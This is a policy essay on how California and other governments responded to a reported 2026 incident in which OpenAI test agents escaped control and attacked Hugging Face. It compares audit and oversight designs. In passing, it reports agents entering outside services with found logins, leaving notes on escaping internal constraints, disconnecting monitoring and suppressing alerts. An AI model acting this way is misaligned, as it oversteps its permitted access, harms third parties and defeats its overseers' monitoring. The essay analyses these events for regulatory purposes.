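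Excluding tests from reporting makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. If they had to report every success, they might test less and send officials more reports than they could handle. This reason no longer applies once a model has left the test and entered somebody else's servers. That is an accident, and it affects the victim in the same way whether or not it began as a test.

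Even a reportable incident need not become public. Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts those reports from the state's public records law. The exemption may encourage companies to be frank, and judging by the nuclear operators' institute, confidential reporting can work if the body receiving the reports can act on them. But SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services fine a developer or stop a test, and only the attorney general can sue to enforce the law.

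Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but did not consider the work done. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's first, broader bill in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 after Wiener softened it to overcome industry opposition.

At the time of the intrusion, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping its controls. Others may have had better controls or less capable models, or they may have not disclosed escapes, and SB 53 gave outsiders no way to find out which.

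### Fifteen attorneys general

In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told Sam Altman that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. All fifteen are Republicans, so concern about the incident extended beyond the Democrats who govern California.

The letter repeats press reports of earlier warning signs. An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and in some earlier tests monitoring systems had been disconnected. The attorneys general also wrote that OpenAI's agents had used logins they found online to enter four other services, which the letter does not name.

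The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and make sure nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing. They also asked it to stop testing its models' most advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it could test them safely. Developers use these tests to learn whether a model is dangerous, so a company that stopped them could release a model knowing less about its risks. But the attorneys general were right that a test that attacks a bystander is itself dangerous.

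The letter was a warning and imposed no penalty. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th, and sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November. The claims from the complaint described here are allegations that no court has yet tested.

California's central claim is that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it was careful. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also claims OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

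The complaint's most damaging allegation is that OpenAI told the public about only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

A count of incidents doesn't show how serious they were, and some of the undisclosed ones may have been trivial, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it should have been blocked from. But nobody outside OpenAI could check, not even the state's investigators, if the state is right. The Public Oversight Board had no subpoena power and waited in vain for the accounting firms' documents. Bonta also got little, by his own account, but he had a subpoena and could then ask a judge to intervene.

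OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He added that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

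Pusateri has a point about being singled out. The complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including, as Boone notes, its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the companies that publish their failures are the ones that get sued, their rivals will publish less. The remedy is to require every developer to report the same kinds of incident. None of this answers the allegation that OpenAI held back two thirds of its own incidents.

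### How much could the state win?

Bonta sued under two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both laws apply to all businesses and are far older than SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the size of the sanction depends heavily on what the judge counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users instead, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

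Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the practices, and change how it works. A court order to change could matter more than any fine, because a developer that ignored it would be in contempt of court. But the case could take years, and by then OpenAI will probably be testing very different models.

A developer bears only part of the harm it causes, which the nuisance claim tries to address. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's unsafe experiments. In the earlier formula, a successful claim would raise *L*, the developer's loss from exposure, toward what everyone else stands to lose.

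But a lawsuit of this kind deters less than routine inspection. Lawsuits probably helped make chemical plants safer, but accidents there are hard to hide. When an AI agent escapes from a test, the developer may be the only one that could know, and it may not notice.

### Audits that nobody has to buy

On 9 September Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. One of them, SB 813, had started out closer to the PCAOB. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version with an "advanced safety standard" and a new state commission to oversee the system.

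Legislators removed the commission and the state standards from the bill on 24 August, a month after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the intrusion. The next day, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, welcomed the changes in a letter but still opposed the bill. The state Senate accepted the amended version by 37 votes to 0.

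The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out by 1 January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations" that can assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether these organizations have the necessary expertise and are free of control by the companies they assess, and must have procedures for suspending or removing them. But no developer has to hire one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework".

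A developer that wants an assessment may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Andersen's fees didn't depend on the result either, but Enron was free to hire a different auditor the next time, and a developer is equally free to change verifiers.

SB 813 also gives developers a reason to want a favourable report. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This may persuade some developers to pay for audits they would otherwise skip. But because a favourable audit helps a developer defend itself in court, the provision will also tend to draw business to verifiers known for giving them.

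AB 1405, the other bill, regulates people who audit companies' compliance with California's AI laws. The state must set up a registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on nobody may do these audits without registering, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A summary on CalMatters lists rules familiar from accounting. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit where a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not retaliate against its own whistleblowers. The state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry.

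The Business Software Alliance argues that this is premature, because auditing methods are still developing and the state should decide which uses of AI need an outside check before it licenses people to do the checking. It also fears that a state designation would give credibility to organisations that have not earned it. That worry is sound, since a clean peer review gave Andersen credibility for years.

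The Alliance's other arguments are less convincing. It complains that SB 813 leaves unclear who will identify the standards that courts should consider, but it also welcomed the removal of the commission that would have set them. It prefers risk management programmes and impact assessments, in which companies assess themselves, as chemical companies did in their annual reports under Responsible Care.

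OpenAI broke with its trade association and supported both bills once they reached the governor. On the same day it urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements for the whole country.

### The November proposals

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models. In the same order, Newsom told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405 and convened four outside experts.

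The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its main recommendations, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists them, would replace a good deal of SB 53's trust with verification:

- The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers.
- Developers would have to accept independent testing and verification throughout training, development and release.
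- They would report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Checking models during development matters because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. Most evaluators until now have seen only the finished product, and by then the attack would already have happened.

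The shutdown power would be the most severe sanction any government has held over these companies, but it may be too severe for ordinary use. Shutting down a model that millions of customers rely on would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong, as Andersen's indictment did, so an official might hesitate to order it. The order would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A regulator also needs penalties it can use regularly, such as fines that grow with a company's revenue or an order to suspend one kind of test.

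The cap on self-improvement would need a definition that outsiders can apply. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its own threshold for automated research, which suggests that such a definition will be hard to write. Even supporters describe the proposal differently. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI praising the report for including a ban, while Newsom's office describes a power to impose a cap.

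Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and one of the four experts, said there was more oversight of a developer's cafeteria than of its models. Safety groups were enthusiastic about the recommendations, as was AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, said that developers "do not get to grade their own safety" and promised to move quickly. But the recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts.

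| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a frontier developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow its own framework; report the worst incidents |
| Illinois's law | Signed in July 2026 | Have an independent audit every year |
| SB 813 | Signed; criteria for verifiers due by 1 January 2028 | Nothing |
| AB 1405 | Signed; registry due by 1 January 2029 | Use a registered auditor if it has a covered audit |
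| California's suit | Allegations, filed 16 November | Defend itself; a court could later order changes |
| November recommendations | Proposals | Nothing yet |

### 1978 or 2002?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act less than eight months after Enron went bankrupt. Less than five months have passed since the Hugging Face attack, and California has an ambitious plan and two laws that require little of developers. If AI regulation follows the same timetable, a comparable law may be only a few months away.

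SB 813 looks a lot like the less hopeful outcome of accounting's earlier scandals. Penn Central and the bribery scandals led to a tough congressional report, a bill that died and a voluntary system monitored by outsiders. Legislators removed SB 813's planned state standards and commission even though a scandal had just shown why they might be needed. The Hugging Face attack did too little harm to overcome the industry's objections by itself. Even Enron might have led only to a weaker law if WorldCom had not followed.

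California nevertheless has advantages that Congress lacked in 1978. SB 53 is already law, the attorney general is in court, and a new governor has promised a bill. Most of the leading American developers also have their headquarters in the state. However, Congress could override state law with a milder national law.

Federal policy currently favours the companies. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that in late September, while Newsom was deciding which bills to sign, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed self-regulation over government oversight. CAISI, the federal testing centre, reviews models only if their developers agree and can't block a release.

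The European Union's code of practice is also voluntary, but it is backed by a binding law, the AI Act. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse must show this some other way. Fines under the Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $33 billion, that is about $1 billion, or a thousand times SB 53's maximum for one violation. That fine would exceed the cost of the cheaper six-week delay in the earlier calculation, but not the cost of losing customers for a year.

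### Three designs for an overseer

If California or Congress does legislate, it has three main models to choose from.

A government regulator would write the rules, send its own inspectors and punish violations, as the PCAOB does for auditors. A levy could fund it. Its main difficulty would be finding people who understand frontier models and will work for a government salary.

Under a system of licensed verifiers, the state would approve private organisations and require developers to hire one of them. SB 813 has the same design without the requirement. This system could start sooner, because groups such as METR and Apollo Research already do similar work. Competition between verifiers might also produce better methods.

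A supervised self-regulatory body would follow Mark's proposal for an AI version of FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, and the SEC must approve its rules. Developers know where their own systems are weak, so such a body could probably inspect them cheaply and revise its rules faster than a legislature.

The table judges each design against the six conditions for failure, assuming that the law makes participation compulsory.

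| Condition | State regulator | Licensed verifiers | Supervised self-regulatory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms control the overseer | Removed, if a levy funds it | Removed, if the licensing agency is independent | Reduced; developers share control with outside directors |
| Inspectors depend on the inspected | Removed, except for staff who hope to be hired | Remains, if the developer chooses and pays | Reduced; no single developer can dismiss an inspector |
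| Firms control the rules | Removed | Removed only if the state writes the standards | Reduced; the agency can reject a rule |
| Sanctions are weak | Removed, if fines grow with revenue | Remains, unless failing a review has legal consequences | Reduced, if expulsion means leaving the market |
| Leniency pays | Reduced | Reduced for developers, but not for verifiers | Reduced |
| Failures stay hidden | Removed, if it can demand files and publish | Reduced; verifiers see only what their contract allows | Reduced; members may prefer to keep scandals private |

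Leniency remains profitable under all of these designs, because a developer will always save money by releasing a model sooner. But they all weaken that incentive by binding the developer's rivals too. Much of the cost of a delay comes from customers who switch to a competitor, and that cost shrinks if the competitor has to meet the same standard. It won't disappear while the rules exclude foreign and open-weight models.

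The state regulator removes the most conditions, at least on paper, but its strength depends on politics. The PCAOB's recent history shows that new commissioners and a smaller budget can weaken a regulator without any change in the law. A body run partly by the industry needs a strong government behind it even more, and under current federal policy, a FINRA for AI would face little threat of government action.

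Any of the three would draw on the same few experts. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves are not improper, and the state needs such people, but an inspector who may apply to a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. The KPMG leak exposed this danger at the PCAOB.

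California is closer to having licensed verifiers than any of the other designs, and they most resemble peer review. The November report's proposals would improve this design by letting the state write the standards and making verification compulsory. But developers would still choose their own verifiers if the testing followed SB 813's terms. The state could fix this by assigning a verifier to each developer, collecting the fee itself and receiving the verifier's report first. The Public Oversight Board proposed much the same arrangement for small accounting firms in 2002.
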